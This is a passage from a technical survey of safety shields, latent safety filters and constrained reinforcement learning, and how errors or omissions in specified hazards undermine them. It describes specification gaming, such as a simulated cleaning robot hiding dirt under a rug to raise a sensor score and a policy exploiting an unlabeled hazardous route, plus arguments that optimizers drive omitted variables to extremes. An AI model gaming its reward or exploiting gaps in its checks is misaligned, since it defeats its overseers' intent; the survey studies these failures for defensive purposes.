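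Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a gridworld with bombs and the game Pacman, with between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair. Shields built on simple estimates often earned high rewards but frequently missed the required level of safety when samples were few or moderate. The robust shields met it throughout. They were restrictive at first, and their rewards rose as more samples narrowed the intervals. In a slippery version of Pacman, the intervals from small samples were so wide that no shield could meet the limit, so none could be deployed. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes and the results average three training runs, so the measured safety levels are rough, though the mathematical guarantee doesn't depend on them.

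Samples can also miss an outcome altogether. If an outcome has a 1% chance, a set of 300 samples will miss it about 5% of the time. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues deal with this by assuming either that they know which outcomes are possible or that every possible outcome has at least some minimum probability. Some assumption of this kind is necessary, because no number of samples proves that an outcome can't happen.

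The formula and the labels that determine which states it applies to are inputs to the method, and the intervals don't account for errors in either. If the limit on violations is 5%, the method guarantees that the machine enters F with a probability of at most 5%. The probability that it enters U is then at most 5% plus the probability that it enters the part of U outside F, and nothing limits that second probability. More data may even increase the risk, because a shield with wide intervals keeps the machine out of many states, possibly including some unmarked hazards, and may stop doing so as the intervals narrow. Tappler and colleagues, who learn the whole model of the environment from experience and rebuild the shield as they learn, also take the formula as given.

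### Formulas that nothing can satisfy

Engineers detect some errors in a formula by finding that no controller can satisfy it. They call such a specification *unrealizable*. Much of the work on finding and fixing these errors uses GR(1), a restricted form of temporal logic that computers can process quickly. A GR(1) specification lists *assumptions* about what the environment does and *guarantees* that the system must provide if those assumptions hold.

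Maoz and Shalom (2021), in *Unrealizable Cores for Reactive Systems Specifications*, describe a lift that serves three floors. Among other things, the lift must start on the first floor, must not go up unless someone has requested it, and must keep returning to the second floor. If nobody ever presses a button, the lift can't leave the first floor, so it can't satisfy all three requirements. They form an *unrealizable core*, a set of guarantees that conflict with each other until an engineer removes any one of them.

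The lift has six such cores, and the rule against going up without a request is in all of them. It is therefore the only requirement whose removal or relaxation can repair the specification on its own. Adding requirements never repairs it, for the same reason that enlarging the forbidden set never enlarges the safe set.

Maoz and Shalom also examined 227 specifications that undergraduates had written for Lego robots. Forty were unrealizable, and 28 of these had more than one core, so resolving the first conflict may well leave the specification unrealizable. The cores contained about 5 guarantees out of 25, which should make the conflicts easier to find, though Maoz and Shalom didn't test this with engineers. The students had no earlier experience with temporal logic, so the rate of 40 in 227 is weak evidence about professionals.

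An engineer can repair an unrealizable specification by requiring less of the system. *The Challenges in Specifying and Explaining Synthesized Implementations of Reactive Systems* (2019) describes a device that must eventually grant every request from two users but must not grant any while a signal is off. If the signal stays off, the device can't meet both requirements. The suggested repair no longer requires the device to grant a request while the signal is off.

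The other way is to assume more about the environment. *Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) describes an algorithm that finds how the environment could force any system to violate the specification, then proposes assumptions that rule this behavior out. This makes the specification realizable on paper, but the real environment may still behave in the ways the assumptions exclude. An engineer who accepts a false assumption hides the conflict without resolving it.

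A mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The specification is realizable only because it assumes that high water and methane never occur together. In *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025) trained controllers where this assumption held and then tested them where it sometimes failed. A fixed shield that enforced both rules, but allowed any action when they conflicted, had a success rate of 100% in training and 0% in the test.

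Their own shield monitors the environment for violations of the assumptions. When it detects one, it weakens the assumptions to fit what just happened and checks whether the specification is still realizable. If it isn't, a learning program weakens the guarantees until it is, and the software builds a new shield. For the pump, the program changed the first rule so that the pump must run when the water is high *and there is no methane*. With this repair, the success rate was 100% in both training and the test, and the rewards were close to those of the fixed shield.

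Success here means complying with the repaired rules, which put methane ahead of flooding. That is probably the right priority for a mine, but relaxing the methane rule instead would also have removed the conflict, and logic alone can't determine which accident is worse. The repaired specification also needs a new assumption that the methane will always eventually clear for two steps so the pump can catch up.

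Georgescu and colleagues prove that repairs of this kind still allow any behavior the old guarantees allowed, so F can shrink but never grow. The shield can still become stricter, because weaker assumptions allow more behavior from the environment. In their second test, the submarine game Seaquest, oxygen began to run out twice as fast as the specification assumed. The repaired shield kept the rule against running out of oxygen but no longer reached all the divers it was supposed to. The method can't add a hazard that nobody listed, because hitting one wouldn't violate an assumption and so wouldn't trigger a repair.

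### Formulas that do nothing

A formula can also fail by having no effect. Suppose a shield has the rule "whenever the fog signal is on, stay below cell 10", but nobody has connected the fog signal. The rule always holds and never restricts the vehicle, which engineers call *vacuity*. Ball and Kupferman explain the usual check in *Vacuity in Testing*, which is to replace part of the formula with something much harder to satisfy and see whether the formula still holds. If we replace "stay below cell 10" with something impossible, the rule still holds because the signal never comes on.

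Such rules seem to be common. Ball and Kupferman quote an earlier report on hardware design in which about 20% of specifications typically passed vacuously in the first verification runs, and every such pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment. In *Inherent Vacuity for GR(1) Specifications*, Maoz and Shalom (2020) found that vacuous parts were also common in GR(1) specifications.

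Some vacuity can be detected from the formula alone, before any system exists. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* (Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues) gives the example of a specification that requires an eventual grant whenever the system is busy and also whenever it isn't. The condition "busy" therefore has no effect on what the specification requires. The designer may have meant to specify two different responses and typed the same one twice.

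A checker that treats numerical thresholds as unrelated symbols will miss redundancies that depend on their values. *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2016) discusses a formula that requires the speed to exceed 100 within 10 time units, or to exceed 80 within 10 time units after some moment in the first 10. Any speed above 100 is also above 80, so the first condition is redundant and the formula only requires a speed above 80 within 20 time units.

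These checks catch two of the three mistakes in the vehicle's specification. The boundary at 4 makes the specification unrealizable from (3,3), so a computer finds the error before the vehicle moves. The unconnected fog signal is an omission, but the vacuity check finds it because the rule is still there to test. The boundary at 12 passes both checks because the formula is satisfiable and restricts the vehicle, though in the wrong place. A cliff that no rule mentions also goes undetected. Ball and Kupferman note that the designer often writes the specification, so behavior missing from it has probably escaped the designer's attention too.

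A second reader might not catch such an error. Participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment often approved rules that allowed a loss, and rewriting the formulas as indented English or decision trees did not significantly change how often they were right. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed people can readily interpret specifications in temporal logic, and none had tested the claim on anyone but their own authors.

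## Robots that learn what counts as failure

An engineer can write a formula for a cliff because it has a position. A formula for "the bag of sweets is about to spill" is harder to write, because it would need the position of every sweet in the bag and a model of how the bag deforms when a robot pulls on it. But anyone can tell from a photograph whether there are sweets on the table. A *latent safety filter* is a shield whose forbidden set F comes from such judgments. People label camera images as failures or not, and a classifier learns the difference.

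### From labeled images to a shield

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter from four parts:

- The *encoder* compresses each camera image into a list of numbers z, called the latent state.
- The *world model* predicts the next latent state z′ from z and the robot's action a.
- The *failure classifier* computes a score ℓ(z), which is negative for states that resemble labeled failures and positive for the rest. F is the set where ℓ(z) < 0.
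- The *value function* V(z) is the lowest score the robot will reach if it acts as safely as it can from now on: V(z) = min{ℓ(z), maxₐ V(z′)}.

This is the V of the previous section, except that the classifier's score replaces the distance to a hazard and learned predictions replace a known model of motion. The states with V(z) < 0 form the learned backward reachable tube. Computing V also produces a fallback policy, which picks the action with the highest V and takes over when a proposed action would lead to a state where V is too low.

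To teach a robot arm not to spill an open bag of Skittles, Nakamura and colleagues recorded 1,000 random motions, 150 clean lifts and 150 spills, and labeled the images by hand. They also simulated an arm that lifts a block from between two others without knocking them over. In simulation, the filter cut failures from 36% to 20% of 50 runs and raised successes from 64% to 80%. In one failing run, the classifier first detected a failure at step 28, when the blocks had fallen, but V had turned negative at step 14, when they began to tip.

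A labeling gap in the classifier also affects V, the filter and the fallback policy. Suppose a robot has only one path open to it, and the correct scores along the path are 0.8, 0.3 and −0.6. V at the start is the lowest of these, −0.6, so the filter intervenes. If the labelers overlooked the failure at the end and the classifier gives it a score of 0.5, V at the start is 0.3 and the filter does nothing. The fallback policy may also steer the robot into the unlabeled failure, much as the shield in the previous section made the vehicle accelerate off the cliff.

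The gap can also affect the encoder and world model if they are trained together with the classifier. Nakamura and colleagues trained the Skittles classifier after the world model, so its labels couldn't affect the encoder or world model. In the block task they trained the classifier and world model together, so a wrong label could also change which details of an image the encoder keeps.

Gaps in the other training data also affect the filter. When a simulated car's recordings contained no right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. Nakamura and colleagues therefore limit their assurance to the robot's own "representation of the world".

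### A hazard the camera doesn't show

Correct labels don't help if the robot's sensors can't detect what the labels describe. Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hotplate. The wax must not exceed 72°C, and a filter should lift the pan in time. The failure labels came automatically from an infrared camera, based on the average brightness of the wax. (A small hot spot could therefore exceed 72°C without counting as a failure, which is a minor omission in F.)

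Kim and colleagues trained one filter on color images alone and another on color and infrared images. In 20 trials each, the filter with infrared always lifted the pan before the wax overheated, while the color-only filter failed to lift it in 17 trials, or 85%. Each trial ended when the pan was lifted or the learned classifier flagged a failure, so the 85% is the share of trials without a lift, not the share with a measured burn.

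The color-only filter often intervened, sometimes long before the limit, but its fallback policy left the pan on the hotplate, partly because its world model made inaccurate predictions. Looking 16 steps ahead, the color-only model wrongly predicted overheating in 15% of cases, compared with 0.4% for the model with infrared. In one recording, it predicted that the wax would overheat even though the arm was lifting the pan. If the model predicts that lifting the pan is as dangerous as leaving it in place, a policy that maximizes V won't favor lifting.

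In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle heated up inside a hot zone, but color images showed the damage only after it left. The color-only filter learned to stop the vehicle inside the zone, where it overheated without the images ever showing the damage.

Kim and colleagues looked for a test that would reveal such a gap before deployment. Let Y be the safety label and X the image. The *entropy* H(Y) measures the uncertainty about the label before anyone sees the image, and H(Y|X) measures what remains afterwards. The difference is the *mutual information*:

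I(Y;X) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

To estimate it, they trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the encoder's output. The probe's error, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the correct label, is at least H(Y|X) on average. Subtracting the average error from H(Y) therefore gives a lower-bound estimate of the mutual information. Dividing by H(Y) puts the result on a scale from 0, where the image contains no information about the label, to 1, where the image fully determines it.

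For the wax, color images scored 0.221 and infrared images 0.801. Their plain accuracies were much closer, at 87.0% and 96.9%, because most of the images were safe. In the 16-step test, only about 10% of the wax outcomes were unsafe. If the share was similar here, a probe that labeled every image "safe" would have been about 90% accurate, which is better than the color probe. *Balanced accuracy*, which averages the accuracy on safe and unsafe images, was 62.6% for color and 98.3% for infrared. If 10% of the images were unsafe, the color probe would have recognized only about a third of the overheated ones.

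Kim and colleagues then trained a third filter that received only color images but had to reconstruct the infrared images during training. It lifted the pan in all 20 trials. Its mutual information was still only 0.15, because the extra training can't add information to a color image. The filter couldn't detect precisely when to lift the pan, so it intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the filter with infrared.

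### A hazard the model can't predict

In another experiment, Kim and colleagues had the arm tilt an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. They counted a spill as a failure once more than five grains were visible outside the bottle. A color camera can detect a spill, but before the tilt it can't detect whether the bottle contains rice. A touch sensor on the robot's finger gives some indication of that.

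In 50 trials with a full bottle, the color-only model gave a spill probability below 20% to more than half of the action sequences that caused a spill. The model with touch did so only once. Missing information may not fully explain the low probabilities. Half of the training recordings used a full bottle, so a well-calibrated model that couldn't tell the bottles apart should have predicted closer to 50% for a steep tilt.

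The mutual-information test misses this problem. Color images scored 0.962 on it because they show a spill once it has happened. The average quality of the 16-step predictions was also almost the same for the color-only model and the model with touch. The difference appeared only in cases where the two models disagreed, of which the color-only model got 25% right and the model with touch got 75% right.

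Kim and colleagues addressed this by adjusting the threshold for intervening, using *conformal calibration*. They wanted the filter to accept at most 12% of the action sequences that cause a spill, so they sorted the 50 recorded spills by predicted probability and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest value. At most about 6 in 51 new spills should then fall below the threshold, provided they resemble the recorded ones. The threshold was 2% for the color-only model and 24% for the model with touch.

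With these thresholds, both filters let a full bottle spill in 14% of trials, close to the target. But when the bottle was empty and pouring was harmless, the filter with touch allowed it in 60% of trials and the color-only filter in 18%. The calibration had eliminated most of the missed spills but added needless refusals.

### Forbidding the unfamiliar

Labelers can mark only the failures that appear in the recordings. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a simulated car and a failure region it never entered in the training data. When the world model had to predict a drive into this region, it predicted that the car would teleport out to a safe place. A value function that relies on this prediction will treat the drive as safe.

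Their remedy is to forbid whatever the model can't predict reliably. Several small networks, trained separately, each predict the next latent state, and a number u measures how much they disagree. Disagreement tends to be high where training data was scarce. The classifier's score ℓ(z) is then replaced by

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold. The new score is negative if the classifier reports a failure or if u exceeds ε. This deliberately makes F broader in the hope of covering its omissions.

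Seo and colleagues calibrated ε on held-out recordings of familiar situations so that few familiar predictions exceeded it. This limits false alarms on familiar data, but not how many unfamiliar hazards stay below ε, since nobody has examples of them to calibrate on. In a test whose training data contained no failures, the calibrated filter recognized 95% of unsafe states. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced this to 43%.

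Another test of the filter used a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. Without a filter, 41% of 1,000 runs failed. A filter that used only known failures reduced this to 30%, and adding the uncertainty term reduced it to 20%. The uncertainty term raised successes only from 68% to 72%, because unfinished runs rose from 1% to 8%. It also raised the share of filtered actions from 7% to 38%. A version that learned only from successful runs and treated everything else as unfamiliar failed in 28% of runs, so labeled failures still helped.

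The method depends on the networks disagreeing when they are wrong. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) describes a car that drives onto a slippery patch, where it moves 1.5 times as fast as in training. All the networks had learned from normal ground and made similar wrong predictions. Their disagreement stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

Cao and Bansal instead measure the error. After each step, their filter compares the predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from the new image. It then uses the lowest V among all states within a certain distance of the next prediction. This distance grows with the recent errors, up to a fixed limit. It works like the buffer e in the previous section, except that the filter keeps measuring e while the robot moves.

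Cao and Bansal tested their filter on a robot arm that throws a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, in 480 runs that compared four filters on replayed motions. Under familiar conditions, all four saved many throws that would otherwise have missed. When the camera images arrived ten frames late, the best of the other filters saved only half as many throws as theirs. The uncertainty-based filter did better in a simulated task where an arm had to avoid toppling a vase. It had the fewest failures when they disturbed the world model, but it often stalled because it kept classifying the situation as unfamiliar.

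Comparing predictions with images can't reveal anything that the encoder discards. In *Latent Safety Filters*, Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian (2026) construct a system whose latent predictions are exactly right and always indicate safety while the physical state becomes arbitrarily unsafe. Its prediction error is zero, so Cao and Bansal's filter would never become more cautious. No monitor that receives only the encoder's output can detect the failure. Mootz and colleagues also prove that when the discarded differences shrink over time, a filter can guarantee real safety if it keeps one margin for prediction errors and another for differences in safety between states that the encoder can't distinguish.

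### How much caution the encoder forces

A filter can avoid nearly all failures by refusing almost everything, so a low failure rate is weak evidence that it is good. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) propose a measure of how much an encoder forces a filter to refuse. They group similar latent states and actions into cells and count the safe and hazardous examples in each. If a cell holds nine safe examples and one hazardous one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse all ten to block the hazardous one. The *overlap* is the share of all safe examples that lie in a cell with at least one hazard. They prove that a filter making one decision per cell must refuse at least this share of safe examples to reject every recorded hazard.

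One experiment compared three filter designs in a simulated maze, where a ball has to reach a goal without touching the walls or a randomly placed block. Each filter was calibrated to accept about 2% of all hazards.

| What the filter reads | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model's latent state | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| Latent state of a world model also trained on safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
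| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The calibrated filters can make different decisions within a cell, so they refuse fewer safe actions than the overlap suggests. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. Doubling the number of groups of latent states lowered it to 84–86% for the ordinary world model. That model and the separate encoder kept the same ranking, but the comparison comes from one maze and one world model.

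The ordinary world model's filter accepted 2% of hazards overall, as intended, but the column for block hazards shows that it accepted 15% of those the block caused. Its encoder had dropped the block even though it was visible in the images. Mootz and colleagues confirmed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The filter gave the same result for both scenes in every pair.

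The experiment's training labels counted contacts during the braking that followed a push but not during the push itself, while the evaluation labels counted both. Such a gap needn't break the calibration, because the bound on accepted hazards holds for any classifier, however poorly trained, as long as the calibration labels are right. Poor training usually leads to more refusals. But if the calibration labels omit the same contacts, the bound doesn't cover those hazards.

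### Noisy margins and wrong dynamics

*Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, autumn 2026) compares errors in the hazard boundary with errors in the model of motion. It tests a planner that samples many possible paths and discards those that break a constraint. In a small simulation, a body must reach a goal without hitting a disk or leaving a square workspace.

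Roldan Sanchez and colleagues found that the body reached the goal safely when the margins were exact. When they added random noise to the margins, it stopped far from the goal and broke no constraints. The same happened with a learned margin trained only on data from the part of the workspace to the left of the disk. When the margins were exact but the planner's model of speed had an 80% error, the body reached the goal but broke constraints in three of five runs. The researchers conclude that errors in the margins lead to too much caution, while errors in the dynamics model lead to false confidence.

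Part of the caution may come from the planner judging a path by its worst step. If each of eight steps has independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.35, the lowest noise value averages about −0.5. A path at a constant distance from the disk would therefore look about half a unit closer than it is, on average.

The contrast comes from a small number of runs and also depends heavily on the setup. The noise had no bias toward safety or danger, and the learned margin happened to overestimate danger in the area outside its training data. A margin that underestimates danger causes violations, as the misplaced cliff boundary did in the previous section. Errors in the dynamics can also cause caution, as they did for the car whose training data included no right turns.

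It also matters that the body could stand still, so giving up on the goal was always safe. With the pan of wax, staying still was itself the failure, and a body with momentum can't stop at once. In a separate test by Roldan Sanchez and colleagues, a body moving at a speed of 2 needed 1.67 units to stop and had only 1.6, so it hit the disk even with exact margins.

### Changing the forbidden set while the robot is running

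Correcting a latent safety filter normally means relabeling images and retraining both the classifier and the value function. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by letting the user specify F with an image. A user who doesn't want chocolates swept into one corner of a table shows the robot an image of chocolates in that corner, and the filter forbids every state similar enough to it. During training, *AnySafe* treats random images from the robot's recordings as forbidden, so the value function learns to handle many choices of F.

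The difficulty is defining "similar". In a test with a simulated car, a filter that compared the world model's latent states directly classified 48% of unsafe states as safe. Agrawal and colleagues therefore trained an additional network to judge similarity by the car's position, which lowered that share to 8%. A filter trained for a single fixed region misclassified 4%, so the flexibility reduced accuracy somewhat. The team set the size of the forbidden region by calibrating on pairs of images labeled as similar or not, and could change it later without retraining the filter.

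A test on a real table compared the adjustable filter with three fixed ones, each trained for a different region. When the forbidden image showed objects between two of those regions, only the adjustable filter detected the danger.

Users can therefore repair some omissions as soon as they notice them, but only with images like those in the world model's training data. What an image forbids also depends on the similarity labels. In the sweeping task, the labels reflected only the objects' positions, so a photograph of a broken plate would probably forbid the place where the plate lay rather than forbid breaking plates.

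## Constrained reinforcement learning with an incomplete cost function

The shields and filters described so far check each action as a system proposes it. Constrained reinforcement learning instead uses the forbidden set as a training signal, so an error in the set changes which behavior the system learns.

The designers write a cost function c(s, a), usually 1 if action a in state s is forbidden and 0 otherwise. Let J_R(π) be the expected total reward of a policy π and J_C(π) its expected total cost. Training then looks for the policy that achieves

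max J_R(π), subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where d is the budget. The constraint limits only an average. A budget of 0.1 allows a policy that incurs a cost of 1 on one trip in ten, and as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out, a theorem about expected cost doesn't guarantee that every single run is free of violations.

A common method turns the constraint into a price. It trains the policy to maximize

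J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d),

where λ ≥ 0 is the *Lagrange multiplier*, the price of one unit of cost in units of reward. When the cost is over budget, the software raises λ, which makes forbidden actions less attractive. When the cost is under budget, it lowers λ, if necessary to zero. Once λ settles, it equals the extra reward that the best policy would gain per unit of extra budget.

### Where a labeling error counts

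Let c*(s, a) be the true cost, and let N(s, a) be the expected number of times that policy π takes action a in state s during a run. The expected total cost is the sum of these visits multiplied by the cost of each:

J_C(π) = Σ N(s, a) c(s, a).

The true expected cost has the same form, with c* in place of c. Subtracting one from the other gives

true cost = specified cost + Σ N(s, a) [c*(s, a) − c(s, a)].

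The bracketed term is the labeling error. With costs of 0 and 1, it is +1 for a forbidden state that the cost function omits, −1 for an acceptable state that it wrongly forbids, and 0 for a correct label. An error therefore matters in proportion to how often the policy visits the mislabeled state. Designers can measure labeling errors only in the data they have, which usually comes from other policies, and training changes how often the policy visits each state.

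For example, a delivery company might train a system to choose between three routes with a budget of zero.

| Route | Reward | True cost | Specified cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 15 | 1 | 0 |

If C made up 1% of past trips, 99% of past trips are labeled correctly and the average error is 0.01 per trip. But C has the highest reward and no specified cost, so the trained policy takes it every time. The true cost is 1 per trip, a hundred times the average error in the company's data, while the training log records no violations.

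The factor of 100 is the ratio between how often the trained policy takes C and how often C appears in the data. Nothing in the training limits this ratio, so the average error in the data does not limit the true cost. If C had never appeared in the past trips, the company would have found no errors, and the policy would still take C every time. But if C had earned 9 instead of 15, the same wrong label would have done no harm.

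### What the multiplier reveals

Now remove C, raise the budget to 0.1 and add a poor route D, which earns 2 at no cost. With correct labels, the best policy takes B on 10% of trips and A on the rest, for an average reward of 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 10 = 10.2. The multiplier settles at 2, because at that price B is worth 12 − 2 = 10, the same as A. (With a budget of zero, any price of 2 or more would keep the policy off B, so the final value would be harder to interpret.)

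Suppose someone wrongly marks A with a cost of 1. The policy then has to take D on 90% of trips, and its reward falls to 0.1 × 12 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.0. The multiplier rises to 10, where B's reward minus its penalty (12 − 10) equals D's reward of 2.

An engineer who sees a multiplier of 10 knows that the constraint sharply limits reward and can check the labels on the most rewarding forbidden actions, which here are just A and B. The high multiplier can therefore draw attention to over-blocking, as Saltzer and Schroeder expected complaints to do. It doesn't prove that a label is wrong, because the multiplier would also be 10 if A really were dangerous. Nor can engineers use it to detect wrongly forbidden actions that don't reduce the reward. If someone had wrongly marked D instead of A, the reward would have stayed at 10.2 and the multiplier at 2.

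An omission leaves no such trace. If C returns without its label, the policy takes it on every trip, the reward is 15, the specified cost is zero and the multiplier falls to zero. With the correct label, the policy would take C on only 10% of trips, with a reward of 10.5 and a multiplier of 5. Training uses only the reward and the specified cost, and neither depends on whether C is dangerous, so the engineer sees only the first set of numbers, which are the same as if C were safe.

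An omission can be detected if the system learns to predict costs and someone also measures them. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) gives an example with a cost budget of zero and two actions. The safe action earns no reward, and the unsafe one earns 1 at a cost of 1. The data for the cost model didn't include the unsafe event, so the model predicts a cost of zero for both actions. The measured cost raises the multiplier after every round, but the multiplier is applied to the predicted costs, which are the same for both actions, so the policy keeps choosing the unsafe one. The sign of the omission is that the multiplier keeps climbing while the measured cost stays the same. With A mislabeled, by contrast, the multiplier settles once the specified cost fits the budget. This sign appears only if the measurement includes the hazard, which it won't if the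 designers never thought of it.

*Towards Safe World Models* separates such specification errors from *cost underestimation*, in which the designers specified the hazard but the system predicts too low a cost for it. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) explains that underestimation can arise even when every label is right. When a policy is over budget, training favors the actions with the lowest estimated cost. Suppose two actions both have a true cost of 5, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 4 or 6. The lower estimate is 4 in three cases out of four, so it averages 4.5. Training then uses these low values to estimate the costs of earlier states, and the error accumulates.

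Gao and colleagues compared estimated costs with averages over 1,000 episodes and found the estimates consistently too low in both methods they examined. To correct this, they store the unsafe states the system has visited and add an extra cost near them, which considerably reduced violations during training. But they identify unsafe states by the specified cost, so a hazard that the cost function omits is never stored.

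### A cleaning robot that hides dirt

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a cost function on an agent that exploits a bad reward. A simulated robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt and one of which contains a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover the dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty. The true goal is to deliver dirt to the bin, but the sensor can't detect deliveries.

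Osei first ran two hand-written policies on 20 random layouts, one that always covered the dirt and one that always delivered it. Their average sensor scores were almost the same (24.0 and 23.9), but the first delivered nothing and the second delivered 3.6 units.

The main experiment trained two agents on one fixed layout. Both earned reward for raising the sensor score. The second agent also incurred a cost of 1 whenever it covered dirt and another cost of 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the 40-step run ended. These are the two exploits that raise the sensor score without a delivery. Osei fixed the cost multiplier at 2 instead of adjusting it to a budget, so the agent received a reward of 1 and a penalty of 2 for covering a unit of dirt.

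In its final run, the first agent covered two units and delivered none, while the second covered none and delivered two. Both ended with a sensor score of 23. The behavior clearly changed, but the cost function may not be the only cause. Unlike the first agent, the second also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of every training batch. In an earlier version, new experience overwrote the demonstrations in memory, and performance on the true goal fell back toward that of the first agent.

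The reported figures also conflict. Osei describes the second agent as free of both exploits but gives it a total cost of 1 with no covering, which means it was still carrying a unit at the end. The sensor score reportedly rose by 2 for the first agent and 3 for the second, which can't be right if both started on the same layout and finished at 23.

The mathematical part of the study is more useful here. Every unit of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view ends up delivered, covered or still in the robot. Therefore, in every run,

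rise in sensor score = deliveries + total cost.

If the designers could cap the total cost at K, the number of deliveries would be at least the rise in the sensor score minus K, with certainty rather than on average.

That guarantee holds only if the cost function penalizes every exploit. Suppose the robot could also push dirt under the bin. Each push would raise the sensor score by 1 without a delivery or a cost. After four pushes, the formula would imply four deliveries when there had been none. The agent would also have a good incentive to push, because pushing would be about as quick as covering and wouldn't incur the penalty of 2. Osei could rule out such exploits only because Osei had built the whole environment, and acknowledges that the formula may not hold in others.

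### Whether optimization finds the gaps

Several writers argue that strong optimization will usually make omissions worse. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Russell writes that a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the result may be very bad.

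*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible value there. Otherwise the robot could score higher by shifting resources from an omitted attribute to an included one. A hazard missing from both the reward and the cost function is an omitted attribute in this sense.

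Reaching the minimum isn't necessarily a disaster, but a second theorem gives two conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. The first is *compactness*, which roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some unmentioned attribute can fall low enough.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth considers a world with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y, whose total value is x + y. Neither can be negative, and resources limit them to 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20. A system that maximizes happiness alone ends at x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0. If the world started at (3, 3), its value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), its value rises from 4 to 4.25, because beauty was already low and can't fall below zero. Whether omitting beauty from the objective does harm therefore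 depends on the world's starting value.

Neth also objects that compactness rules out any utility function with a limit on how bad things can get, even though omissions can do harm in those cases too. Neth's replacement condition is easier to accept because it requires only that some unmentioned attribute is above its minimum today, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. Fully optimizing the incomplete objective then leaves people worse off than they started. The condition seems right for a serious hazard, such as the risk of running people over, but less so for a minor nuisance that a large gain elsewhere could outweigh.

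All these results assume that whatever the cost function omits competes with the reward for resources. This held for route C, which earned more than the safe route, but would have failed if C had earned 9. It probably fails for many unmarked hazards too. Driving off a cliff, for example, rarely makes a delivery faster. An omission is most worrying where ignoring the hazard saves time, energy or money.

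Another reply is that a system may not optimize very hard. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* discusses an AI that makes widgets. If it has to make as many as possible, or even 10,000, it benefits from more control over the world, but if it has to make only 15, it seems to have less reason to push anything to an extreme. The title suggests that this reassurance may not hold if the AI also tries to make its output as predictable as possible.

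*AGI is likely to be cautious* argues that optimization pushes variables to extremes only when the system's model of its environment is perfect, which it never is in reality. This argument has some force for untried actions, but the policy in the route example has taken C many times during training, so there is no uncertainty about C's reward. Uncertainty about whether C is dangerous wouldn't lead the policy to avoid it, because that danger doesn't affect anything the policy is maximizing.

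Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two remedies. In the first, the robot leaves every unmentioned attribute as it is, so that any gain in the stated objective is a real gain. They concede that this is hard when the set of attributes is large and unknown. In the second, the person keeps updating the objective to cover the attributes that matter most at the time. If the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough, each update brings an improvement until the most important attributes matter equally.

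Neth replies that choosing the right attributes requires measuring how much each one matters, and that people who could do this wouldn't need an incomplete objective. A more modest rule is to stop whenever things are getting worse and then write a better objective. To follow it, a person needs to know only the direction of change. For route C, however, the training log gives the wrong direction, so somebody would have to observe the harm itself.

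Yifru and Baheri (2024), in *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning*, built a system that updates its constraint using human feedback. A person labels new runs of the current policy as safe or unsafe, and the software uses the labels to adjust the thresholds in a temporal-logic formula. In their simulations, the resulting policies performed about as well as policies trained with the correct constraint. But the software learns only the thresholds, and the designers supply the form of the formula. In the earlier cliff example, the system could move the boundary from 12 back to 10, but it couldn't add a constraint for a cliff missing from the formula.

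### Forbidding one exploit at a time

Updates can also turn into an endless series of patches. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls this problem the "nearest unblocked strategy". If a system ranks X highest and its designers penalize X, the next-best option may be a very similar action that just escapes the penalty.

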